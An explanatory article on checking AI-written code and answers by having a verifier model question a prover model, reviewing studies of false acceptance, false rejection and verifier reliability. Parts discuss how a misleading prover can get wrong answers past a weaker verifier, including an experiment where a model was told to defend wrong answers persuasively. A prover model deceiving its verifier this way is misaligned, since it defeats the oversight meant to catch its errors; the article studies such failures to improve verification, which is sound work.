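# Cross-examining a model about its code: how follow-up questions expose errors, and where they fail

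## What it means to question a model about its code

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a great deal of software, and someone has to decide whether it is correct. A reviewer can read the code once and give a verdict, or can first ask a model questions about it, such as what the program returns for an empty list, what value a variable holds after a loop, or which inputs would make it fail. A model can answer such questions whether or not it wrote the program.

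Checking code matters more as writing it gets easier. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding agents, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own, raised productivity in writing code, but code review limited much of that gain. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

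### Who asks, who answers and who decides

A check starts with a program and its *specification*, which describes what the program must do, often in ordinary language. To be correct, the program has to meet the specification on every valid input, so a program that fails on even one in a million is still wrong.

The *solver* is the model that wrote the program. The *prover* is a model that answers questions about the program on its behalf. The *verifier*, which can be a model or a person, asks the questions and decides whether to accept or reject the program. The solver and prover may be the same model or different ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trained models to play prover and verifier, using programs written by people and copies in which a model had inserted bugs. Whether the prover wrote the program affects how much its answers are worth. A prover that did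 not write it can only report its reading of the code, while one that did may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

In *single-pass review*, the verifier reads the code once and reaches a verdict without asking questions. In *cross-examination*, the verifier questions a prover over several rounds and can choose later questions based on earlier answers.

### Wrong verdicts

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a wrong program and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, use it for accepting buggy code, but people who build bug detectors often use it for a false alarm, which is the opposite mistake. Judging a verifier requires both rates, since one that rejects everything makes no false acceptances but is useless. False rejections waste time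 and can also lead to new bugs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that when models rejected correct programs and proposed repairs, some of the repairs broke the programs.

The theory of *interactive proofs*, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1980s, has a stricter pair of terms. It deals with a powerful prover that nobody has reason to trust and a verifier with limited computing power. In the version that Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give, a good protocol has two properties:

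- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover with which the verifier accepts every true claim with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>.
- *Soundness*: whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most ε<sub>s</sub>.

Both error terms are constants no larger than one third, and repetition can shrink them. Completeness requires only one prover that can convince the verifier of true claims, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one that lies as cleverly as it can.

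A standard example shows how questions alone can achieve this. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which network it came from. The test works because the verifier already knows the answer. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different names, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, and the prover can only guess. A false claim survives one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability 1/2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million.

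Language models come with no such guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) points out that a model acting as prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and a model acting as verifier may miss a valid objection or raise a spurious one. Researchers can measure rates of false acceptance and false rejection on a set of programs, but even low rates don't establish soundness, because they cover only the provers tested. A verifier that rarely errs with a sincere prover might do much worse with one that tries to mislead it.

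### A constructed example

Suppose the specification is to take a non-empty list of whole numbers and return the largest product of any non-empty run of consecutive numbers in it. In the list [2, 3, 4], the best run is the whole list, with a product of 24. In [0, 5, 0], the best run is the 5 alone. The program below and the questions and answers that follow it are invented, but the program's loop resembles one that a prover describes in a dialogue published by Hammond and Adam-Day.

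```python
def largest_product(l):
    n = len(l)
    stored = []
    for i in range(n):
        s = l[i]
        for j in range(i + 1, n):
            s = s * l[j]
            stored.append(s)
    stored.append(l[n - 1])
    return max(stored)
```

Python counts positions in a list from 0, so `l[i]` is the number at position i and `l[n - 1]` is the last one. For each starting position, the program sets s to the number there. It then moves right through the rest of the list, multiplying s by each number and storing every product. Finally, it stores the last number in the list and returns the largest stored value.

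The program looks plausible, and it gives the right result on every list of positive whole numbers. The product of such a list is at least as large as any single number in it, and the program stores that product whenever the list has two or more numbers. A tester who tries only lists like [2, 3, 4] will find no errors.

Suppose the verifier begins with an *edge case*, a valid but unusual input, and asks what the program returns for a list with one element, such as [5]. The prover correctly answers that it returns 5. The inner loop does nothing, and the line after the loops stores the last number, which in this list is the only one. The question tested only a one-element list, not a run of one element inside a longer list, but a verifier could easily take the answer to mean that the program handles single numbers properly in both cases.

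Next the verifier asks whether the program stores `s` before or after multiplying it by `l[j]`. The prover answers that the program always stores `s` after multiplying. This is also true, and it doesn't sound like an admission, but it implies a serious error. The shortest run the inner loop can store has two numbers, and the only single number the program ever stores is the last one in the list. So the program should fail whenever the best run is a single number elsewhere in the list.

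The verifier now has a reason to pick [0, 5, 0], and asks for an *execution trace*, the step-by-step record of which lines run and what values the variables take. A correct answer looks like this:

| Start (i) | s at the start | Next position (j) | s after multiplying | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 × 5 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | – | 2 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | – | nothing |
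| after the loops | – | – | – | 0 (the last number) |

When i was 1, the program held the value 5 but multiplied it by 0 before storing anything. All four stored values are 0, so it returns 0 where the specification requires 5. The list [0, 5, 0] is a *counterexample*, a specific valid input for which the program returns the wrong result, and one counterexample is enough to reject the program.

Accepting a program is harder to justify than rejecting it. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that an argument for rejection needs only one line with a bug, while an argument for acceptance must maintain that every line is free of bugs. The true answer about [5] did not show that the rest of the program was correct. A trace on [2, 3, 4] would not have shown it either, because the program gets that list right. The actual trace was decisive because of its input, which the verifier found by thinking through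 the answer about s.

### How a question can help

The question about s helped by directing attention. A careful reader could have worked out the prover's answer from the code, but someone reading ten lines may not stop to consider the order of two of them. There is good evidence for a similar effect in people. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 participants, most with three or more years of professional experience, a code change containing two security weaknesses. Some got an ordinary review request, and others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues. Those told about security were eight times as likely to detect a weakness. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers cut it down to fit the weaknesses in that change. It is uncertain how far this applies to a model acting as verifier, and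 the participants had no prover to answer their questions.

A question can also draw out a claim that the verifier can check. "When i is 1, the program stores 5 × 0" is much quicker to check than "the program is correct." Farrag gives a real example, though the model in it explained its verdict without being cross-examined. The program came from QuixBugs, a collection of small buggy programs, and was meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself on smaller and smaller ones. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, rejected the program and traced the call on 35 and 21. The next two calls were both on 14 and 21, so the program would never finish. A reader can confirm this by working out the remainders by hand. Sedoc and colleagues built a protocol around the same idea for multiple-choice science questions, in which the prover has to break its argument into three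 to five separate claims and the verifier challenges the one that looks weakest.

Finally, an answer can contradict an earlier one. Suppose the prover's opening claim had been that the program checks every run. Its later answer, that the program stores s only after a multiplication, would contradict that claim, because a run of one number involves no multiplication. The verifier would know that at least one answer was wrong without having found the counterexample.

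*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) turned conflicts of this sort into an automatic test, inspired partly by oral thesis examinations. After a model had repaired a buggy program and explained the repair, the researchers made ten altered copies of the buggy program, five with the same bug in a different form and five with a different bug. They had the model explain how to fix each copy, then asked it whether each new explanation also applied to the original program. The model should answer yes for the copies with the same bug and no for the others. If more than half of its ten answers were wrong, the researchers flagged the original explanation as incorrect.

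Human annotators had separately judged 1,756 explanations from three repair systems and found 69% of them incorrect. Averaged over the systems, 92% of the explanations the test flagged were incorrect, and the test caught 64% of the incorrect ones. The 92% is an improvement on flagging every explanation, which would have been right 69% of the time. When the researchers had a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, decide which explanations applied, the results got worse, which suggests that the model's disagreement with itself provided information that another model's opinion did not replace. The models tested were CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, both old by the end of 2026, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

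A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two answers is false. A prover can contradict itself because it misread a correct program, and a verifier that treats every contradiction as a bug will then reject good code. In the repair study, the test wrongly flagged between 9% and 28% of the correct explanations, depending on the system.

### When the answer is wrong and the verifier cannot tell

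Suppose the prover misreads the loop in the invented program. It answers that the program stores s as soon as it sets s to `l[i]`, and again after each multiplication. When the verifier asks for a trace on [0, 5, 0], the prover lists the stored values as 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 and the result as 5.

The verifier asked exactly the right questions, and they were about the faulty lines, but this doesn't help a verifier who takes the prover's word for what those lines do. The trace is full of claims that anyone could check, but only someone who checks them will notice that the 5 is false. The two answers are consistent with each other, because both follow from the same misreading, and they also match the specification. A verifier who cannot follow the code would become more confident and accept a wrong program.

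Nguyen Tung and colleagues expect their own test to miss cases where a model defends faulty reasoning consistently. Sedoc and colleagues observed a worse failure on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were right 15% of the time, compared with 22% for the rest. By their account, the verifier challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it could not evaluate. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro judging, 59% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31% of the rest. These were exam questions, not programs, but a verifier can have the same weakness when it checks code it cannot evaluate.

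In the puzzle of the two networks, the verifier didn't have to trust the prover, because it already knew which network it had shuffled. Someone who asks what a program returns on [0, 5, 0] usually doesn't know the answer, and has to work through the lines or run the program to find it. Running it would expose the false trace, but only for inputs that somebody thinks to try. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a prime-number checker that answers yes only to 3, and so passes a test whose only input is 3.

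## What a single pass of code review misses and wrongly flags

Questioning a prover takes time, so it has to do better than single-pass review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen measured how well models review code without follow-up questions. They used 737 tasks from HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), two public collections of short Python exercises, and from QuixBugs, a third public collection. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy version of it, neither written by the models being tested.

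Jin and Chen used five models as verifiers. Without running any code, each model read a specification and one program and decided whether the program met the specification. There were three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The longest asked for an explanation of the failure and then a corrected program whenever the model answered no. The table gives the error rates in percent, averaged over the three collections with equal weight.

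| Model | False acceptance: verdict only | + explanation | + explanation and fix | False rejection: verdict only | + explanation | + explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 59 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 14 | 10 | 28 | 27 | 35 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 4 | 13 | 62 | 89 | 83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 17 | 21 | 12 | 46 | 37 | 62 |

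Most of the errors were rejections of correct programs. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, but asking for both an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct programs on every collection than asking only for a verdict. It also made the models somewhat less likely to accept buggy programs. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, GPT-4o went from accepting four buggy programs to none, and from rejecting 43 correct programs to 120.

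The prompts had the models give their verdict before writing the explanation or the fix, so writing these did not lead them to report a fault. The request for an explanation or a fix was enough on its own to change the verdict. One possible reason, which Farrag mentions, is that models tend to go along with the premise of a request. They may take a prompt that leaves room for a fix as a sign that something needs fixing.

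### A smaller effect in newer models

Those five models are now old. Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six models that were current in November 2026, mostly small and cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Farrag also found that many of the programs labeled "correct" were not. The MBPP tests that Jin and Chen released never ran their own checks, so any function that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP tasks also covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one bad label could count against a model several times.

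On the programs that remained after this audit, false rejection was 10.6% with the verdict-only prompt and 16.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt. Further checks found more defective programs among the supposedly correct ones, and excluding them lowered the false rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. False acceptance stayed at about 1% with both prompts.

As in the original study, the longer prompt produced roughly one and a half times as many false rejections, but the newer models started from a much lower rate. Bad labels explain only part of this gap. Under Jin and Chen's own scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the "correct" programs with the longest prompt, compared with 60.7% in the original study. Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the prompt, since the increase was 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for the smaller Haiku.

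### Bugs that reviewers accept

Jin and Chen report how often the models accepted buggy code in each collection, but not which types of bug they accepted. QuixBugs was the hardest collection. With the verdict-only prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of its buggy programs and Gemini 22.5%, compared with 7% and 9% on HumanEval. The MBPP rates are weak evidence about subtle bugs, because Farrag found that more than half of the distinct buggy versions did not compile.

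*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) does break down wrong answers by type, for questions such as whether a program always terminates or ever misuses memory. Among the wrong answers of 14 models, 1,069 passed a faulty program and only 148 raised a false alarm, whereas Jin and Chen found the opposite tendency. In 44% of the wrongly passed cases, the model had overlooked the inputs or paths that trigger the fault, a weakness that a verifier targets when it asks about edge cases.

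Bugs that have already survived some testing are harder to catch than planted ones. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were labeled wrong after stronger tests and a check of the labels. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. Across all models and three effort settings, they accepted wrong changes 59% of the time and rejected correct ones 9% of the time. More effort helped Opus, which accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Some of these acceptances are defensible, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not require the behavior that the failing test checks.

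In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether finished implementations were correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time. The best review systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught about a third of the known defects in a set of proposed code changes. The low false acceptance rates on short exercises are therefore weak evidence of how a single pass will do on larger programs.

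### Faults that reviewers imagine

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the stated reason was faulty program logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the specification, 13% were about a supposed boundary mistake, such as using "less than" where "less than or equal" belonged, and 12% were based on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

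A careless question can lead to the same mistakes. In the previous section's example, the specification rules out an empty input list. A verifier that asks what the program does with one will find that it crashes, and may then wrongly reject the program.

But some of the alleged faults were real. Farrag eventually found 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct but failed on valid inputs. One round of checks confirmed 39 of these, and for 29 of the 39, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. So even a complaint that sounds far-fetched is worth testing.

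Even a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. When Jin and Chen's models rejected buggy programs, GPT-4o graded their explanations and found that nearly all described the symptom correctly, but only 38% to 75% matched the recorded type of bug. Farrag's newer models did far better on a different measure, with other models judging that 99.5% of their explanations pointed to the planted change.

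The models' explanations also sometimes contradicted their verdicts. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected a program while describing it as correct. In most of Gemini's contradictions, it accepted a program while pointing out defects in it, so a verifier that reads only the verdict would miss those defects.

### Testing the reviewer's own fix

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the specification. What happens next depends on the results:

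- If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to acceptance.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also changes the verdict to acceptance.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model judges again with the failed tests in view, for up to two rounds. The rejection stands if that settles nothing.

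Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It also let through a few more buggy programs, typically where the tests were weak. More basically, the filter needs tests with known answers, and anyone who has good tests can run the program on them without a reviewer.

Farrag's rerun suggests that the filter doesn't need the full hidden tests. The examples printed in the specification worked about as well, and either way false rejection on the Python programs fell from 12.5% to about 8.6%. The filter overturned only 62 of 195 false rejections, a smaller share than in the original study. In another 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some generated input. That input was valid in 64 of them, and in 57 of those the specification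 supported the fix. Comparing a program with its proposed fix therefore found real counterexamples, which the reviewer's explanation alone could not have established.

### Asking questions and reviewing again

The evidence so far concerns longer instructions, but Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested something closer to cross-examination. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and wrote follow-up questions about each one. A new session of the same model, which saw only the work and the questions, answered them as if it were the author. Another session then reviewed the work again, along with the questions and answers.

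The average number of planted errors found per item rose from 2.64 to 3.03, but the number of false alarms rose from 5.23 to 8.47. The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of reported faults that are real, and *recall*, the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. It is high only when both are high. For the ten programs, F1 fell from 35.4% after a single pass to 28.4% after the exchange.

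The questions don't seem to be the main problem. A second review with no questions or answers scored even worse, and leaving out just the answers made no significant difference. Song blames the demand for new findings, because a reviewer that has already reported the obvious errors starts to invent others. A verifier that only has to accept or reject a program is under less pressure to invent errors, because it can stop when it has no further questions. The scoring also counted every reported fault that Song had not planted as a false alarm, so some of the false alarms may have been real defects.

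### Who should do the reviewing

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared having a solver check its own work with having a different model check it. It used the same 30 items, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The table shows the results for the ten programs. The scoring rules differ from the earlier study's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
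|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a fresh session | 46.9% | 36.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 37.2% |

GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors but raised more false alarms. It also had the advantage of seeing the original request, while the Claude reviewer saw only the code. Without the request, its F1 score on programs dropped to 29.8%. Ten programs are too few to establish that the solver's own model is the better reviewer, but the results don't suggest that an outside model is automatically better.

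The case for using a second model is stronger when there are two reviews. Across all 30 items, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The automatic scorer may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because the items were in Korean and most of the Claude reviews in the run behind this comparison were in English.

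*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies the question on a much larger scale, with 37 models and nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but none involving code. Its measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. This estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

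Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points over the solver alone. If the verifier shares more of the solver's mistakes and accepts 30 of the wrong answers, only 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 4 points.

Lu and colleagues found that gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers and worse at checking their own. One likely reason is that such models already check their work while solving. The Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their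 answers, and the older Qwen2.5 models in no more than 2%.

Something similar may happen with code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own draft helped Codex GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, which had already spent more than twice as long on each task.

The results of Lu and colleagues and of Song seem to conflict, possibly because the errors in the two studies had different origins. Lu and colleagues used the solvers' own mistakes, so a similar verifier was likely to accept the same faulty reasoning. Song's errors were planted in finished work, so a verifier had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a solver's bug comes from misreading the specification, a verifier built on the same model may well misread it in the same way.

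## Questioning models about factual and scientific answers

Some of the earliest experiments in which one language model cross-examined another tested factual claims rather than code. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness hoping to draw out a contradiction. They assumed that a false claim tends to conflict with the model's other answers. If so, a verifier with no more knowledge than the model it questions can still find errors by asking about related facts and comparing the answers.

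### Looking for contradictions

The model under questioning had made the claim itself, so it was both solver and prover. The examination had three stages:

1. The verifier reads the claim and writes questions to test it, and the prover answers them.
2. The verifier reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
3. The verifier decides whether the claim is correct. An unclear decision counts as a rejection.

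In one example, the prover claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, it said that beards were not common among emperors. In reply to a follow-up question, it said that no known record or painting shows Augustus with one. The verifier rejected the claim.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four public collections. The table shows the results when the 2023 version of ChatGPT questioned itself. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in percent, for detecting false claims. For comparison, the researchers also tested two simpler methods. One asked the model whether it was sure of its claim, and the other told it to answer "I don't know" when unsure.

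| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 82 / 25 | 80 / 18 | 85 / 29 | 78 / 36 |
| "I don't know" | 49 / 52 | 49 / 67 | 63 / 61 | 70 / 61 |
| One cross-examination | 85 / 71 | 83 / 72 | 75 / 75 | 84 / 77 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 87 / 76 | 85 / 81 | 82 / 76 | 87 / 84 |

When asked if it was sure, ChatGPT usually confirmed its false claims. Cross-examination caught about three quarters of them. It also wrongly rejected about 3% of the true claims on LAMA and 18% on PopQA, calculated using ChatGPT's original accuracy on each collection.

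Cohen and colleagues conclude that the follow-up questions were important, but their comparison probably overstates the effect. They compared examinations without follow-ups, apparently run only once, with the majority vote of three full examinations. Leaving out the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 by between 0.2 and 4 points relative to one full examination. Most of the benefit of cross-examination seems to have come from the first set of questions and from repeating the whole examination.

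The researchers also had the models give false answers deliberately. ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98% of these, compared with 71% to 77% of its ordinary errors. A model can catch a false claim more easily when it has the right answer available, so tests with invented errors may make a verifier look better than it is.

The method fails when the prover's answers are wrong but agree with each other. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. When asked for the number of corners, it again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each, which is true of a cube. In a sample of 96 examinations, the prover answered at least one question wrongly in about 80% of the cases where the verifier accepted a false claim.

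Later methods rely on the same assumption. *InterrogateLLM* (2024), for example, has a model reconstruct the original question from its answer several times, and treats differences between the reconstructions as a sign that the answer is false. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues studied errors that this kind of check is likely to miss. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and singled out the errors that the model repeated every time. These repeated errors were about as common in larger models, or slightly more common, while other errors became rarer. On the repeated errors, a detector that looked for disagreement among the samples did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Questions about related facts might still expose some of these errors, but the study did not test this.

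### Writing questions from an explanation

In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) questioned a model about the explanation it gave for its answer. Their system breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and looks for statements it can connect. A language model turns these into yes-or-no questions, and the system records the answer consistent with the explanation. If the model under examination answers differently, it has contradicted itself.

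One original question described two guests at a charity dinner, one donating items for auction and the other handing out flyers, and asked who was giving. The model answered that the second guest was, although it explained that the first was giving items and the second was giving information. The system then asked whether donating items implies giving items, and the expected answer was yes. The system cannot detect when an explanation conflicts with the answer it is meant to support.

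Annotators rated questions about 20 explanations from one model. The top rating meant that a question could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. With the best settings, 45% of the system's attempts earned that rating, compared with 38% when a language model wrote the questions without the extra structure. But the system failed to produce a complete question and answer in 30% of its attempts, compared with 7% for the language model alone. Asking for three questions per explanation instead of one also lowered the share with the top rating from 38% to 22%, averaged over all versions of the system. Villa and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers the questions exposed.

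### Accepting answers that survive a challenge

Sedoc and colleagues call their protocol of separate claims and challenges *prover-verifier deliberation*. At each turn, the verifier can accept the prover's answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim behind it. After a challenge, the prover must defend that claim or change its answer. If the verifier has not decided after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected. The verifier sees the prover's stated argument but not its private reasoning.

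The goal is to pick out the answers that a user can rely on, not to get more questions right. The high-confidence set contains the answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed. *Coverage* is the share of all questions whose answers are in this set, and precision now means the share of those answers that are right. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

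| Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, told to challenge by default | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Itself, in a single call | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

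High precision alone does not show that the verifier helps much. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been almost as precise. The GPT pair's precision is more impressive because GPT-5.4 answered only 77.8% correctly. But its verifier withheld more than half of the answers, and most of the withheld answers were correct.

In the single-call version, Sonnet wrote both sides of the dialogue in one response. It accepted every answer until the researchers required it to raise at least one challenge. With that rule, precision was about the same as when Haiku was a separate verifier, which suggests that splitting an argument into claims is useful in itself. But 70% of the answers Sonnet withheld were right, compared with 52% for Haiku, so it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

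Asking Sonnet the same question eight times worked at least as well. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This took eight calls per question, while questioning by Haiku took about three. The two methods also caught different errors. On 12 questions, all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer, and the stricter Haiku verifier withheld 8 of those answers. On the 54% of questions where both methods were confident, 96.3% of the answers were right.

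The results varied between runs. When Sedoc and colleagues ran Sonnet and Haiku again, precision was 93.5% and coverage was 54.5%. In the first run, requiring at least one challenge had seemed to raise precision, but in the second it lowered precision slightly, to 91.1%.

### When the verifier is out of its depth

On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right less often than the rest. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) measured how often each verifier in the same runs accepted wrong and right initial answers unchanged.

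| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (second run) | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

Answers that Haiku accepted were more likely to be right than those it didn't on GPQA Diamond, but not on the harder exam. The reversal there could be due to chance, but there is still no sign that Haiku could tell right answers from wrong ones on that exam. The stronger pair could, although its verifier still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. On the 66 questions about computer science and AI, 69% of the answers its verifier accepted were right, compared with 32% of the rest.

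Zhang and colleagues also tested dishonest provers on GPQA Diamond. They gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defense and informed it that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference may be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's sincere mistakes, but this doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch, because Sonnet lied about all 198 questions, including easy ones, while its sincere mistakes were mostly on questions it found hard.

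### Why errors may not shrink with every round

In the theory of interactive proofs, more rounds can make it very unlikely that a wrong answer is accepted. If a wrong answer passes each round with probability at most q, it passes T rounds with probability at most q<sup>T</sup>. In the puzzle of the two networks, q was 1/2. If q is 0.7, at most 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, of wrong answers pass four rounds.

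This assumes that a wrong answer that has survived three rounds is as easy to catch in the fourth as in the first. That holds in the puzzle because the verifier makes a new random choice each round. But a language model may lack the knowledge to catch some errors in any round.

Suppose the verifier can never catch a particular 30% of errors, and the average chance of an error getting through the first round is still 0.7. Each of the other errors must then have a 4/7 chance of getting through a round, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.7. After four rounds, the share of errors remaining is 0.3 + 0.7 × (4/7)<sup>4</sup>, or about 37%.

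| Rounds | Errors remaining if all are equally catchable | Errors remaining if 30% are uncatchable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 53% |
| 4 | 24% | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

The two cases look the same after one round, so telling them apart requires measuring later rounds. Those rounds catch fewer errors in the second case because the verifier removes the easy ones first. Uncatchable errors make up 43% of the remaining errors after one round and 80% after four.

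Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case for an answer that must pass several separate checks. Whenever errors differ in how easy they are to catch, more of them pass every check than q<sup>T</sup> predicts. Errors that the verifier can never catch also limit the accuracy of the accepted answers. If a share p of all answers is right, the verifier never rejects a right answer, and it never catches a share u of the wrong ones, then this accuracy cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)u). With p = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the limit is 77%, no matter how many checks there are.

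The formula can be far off even when every error can in principle be caught. In one of Han's numerical examples, half of the answers are right and a single check catches 70% of the errors on average. If all errors were equally easy to catch, 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With a moderate spread in how easy they are to catch, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If the verifier also sometimes rejects right answers, extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable, because they remove right answers while the errors that are hardest to catch remain.

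These are calculations, not measurements of real dialogues. Rounds of questioning could work better than separate checks, because a verifier can build on earlier answers, or worse, because a prover with access to the earlier questions can fit its later answers to them. Sedoc and colleagues do not report how many errors survived each round. When they replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average number of rounds rose from 1.9 to 14.3 while precision stayed at 97.3%. But coverage rose from 57% to 75%, and the new set-up allowed up to six attempts per question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more rounds.

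Han recommends making the verifier less like the solver, for example by using a different model family or source of evidence, instead of adding checks. The evidence on model families is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer.

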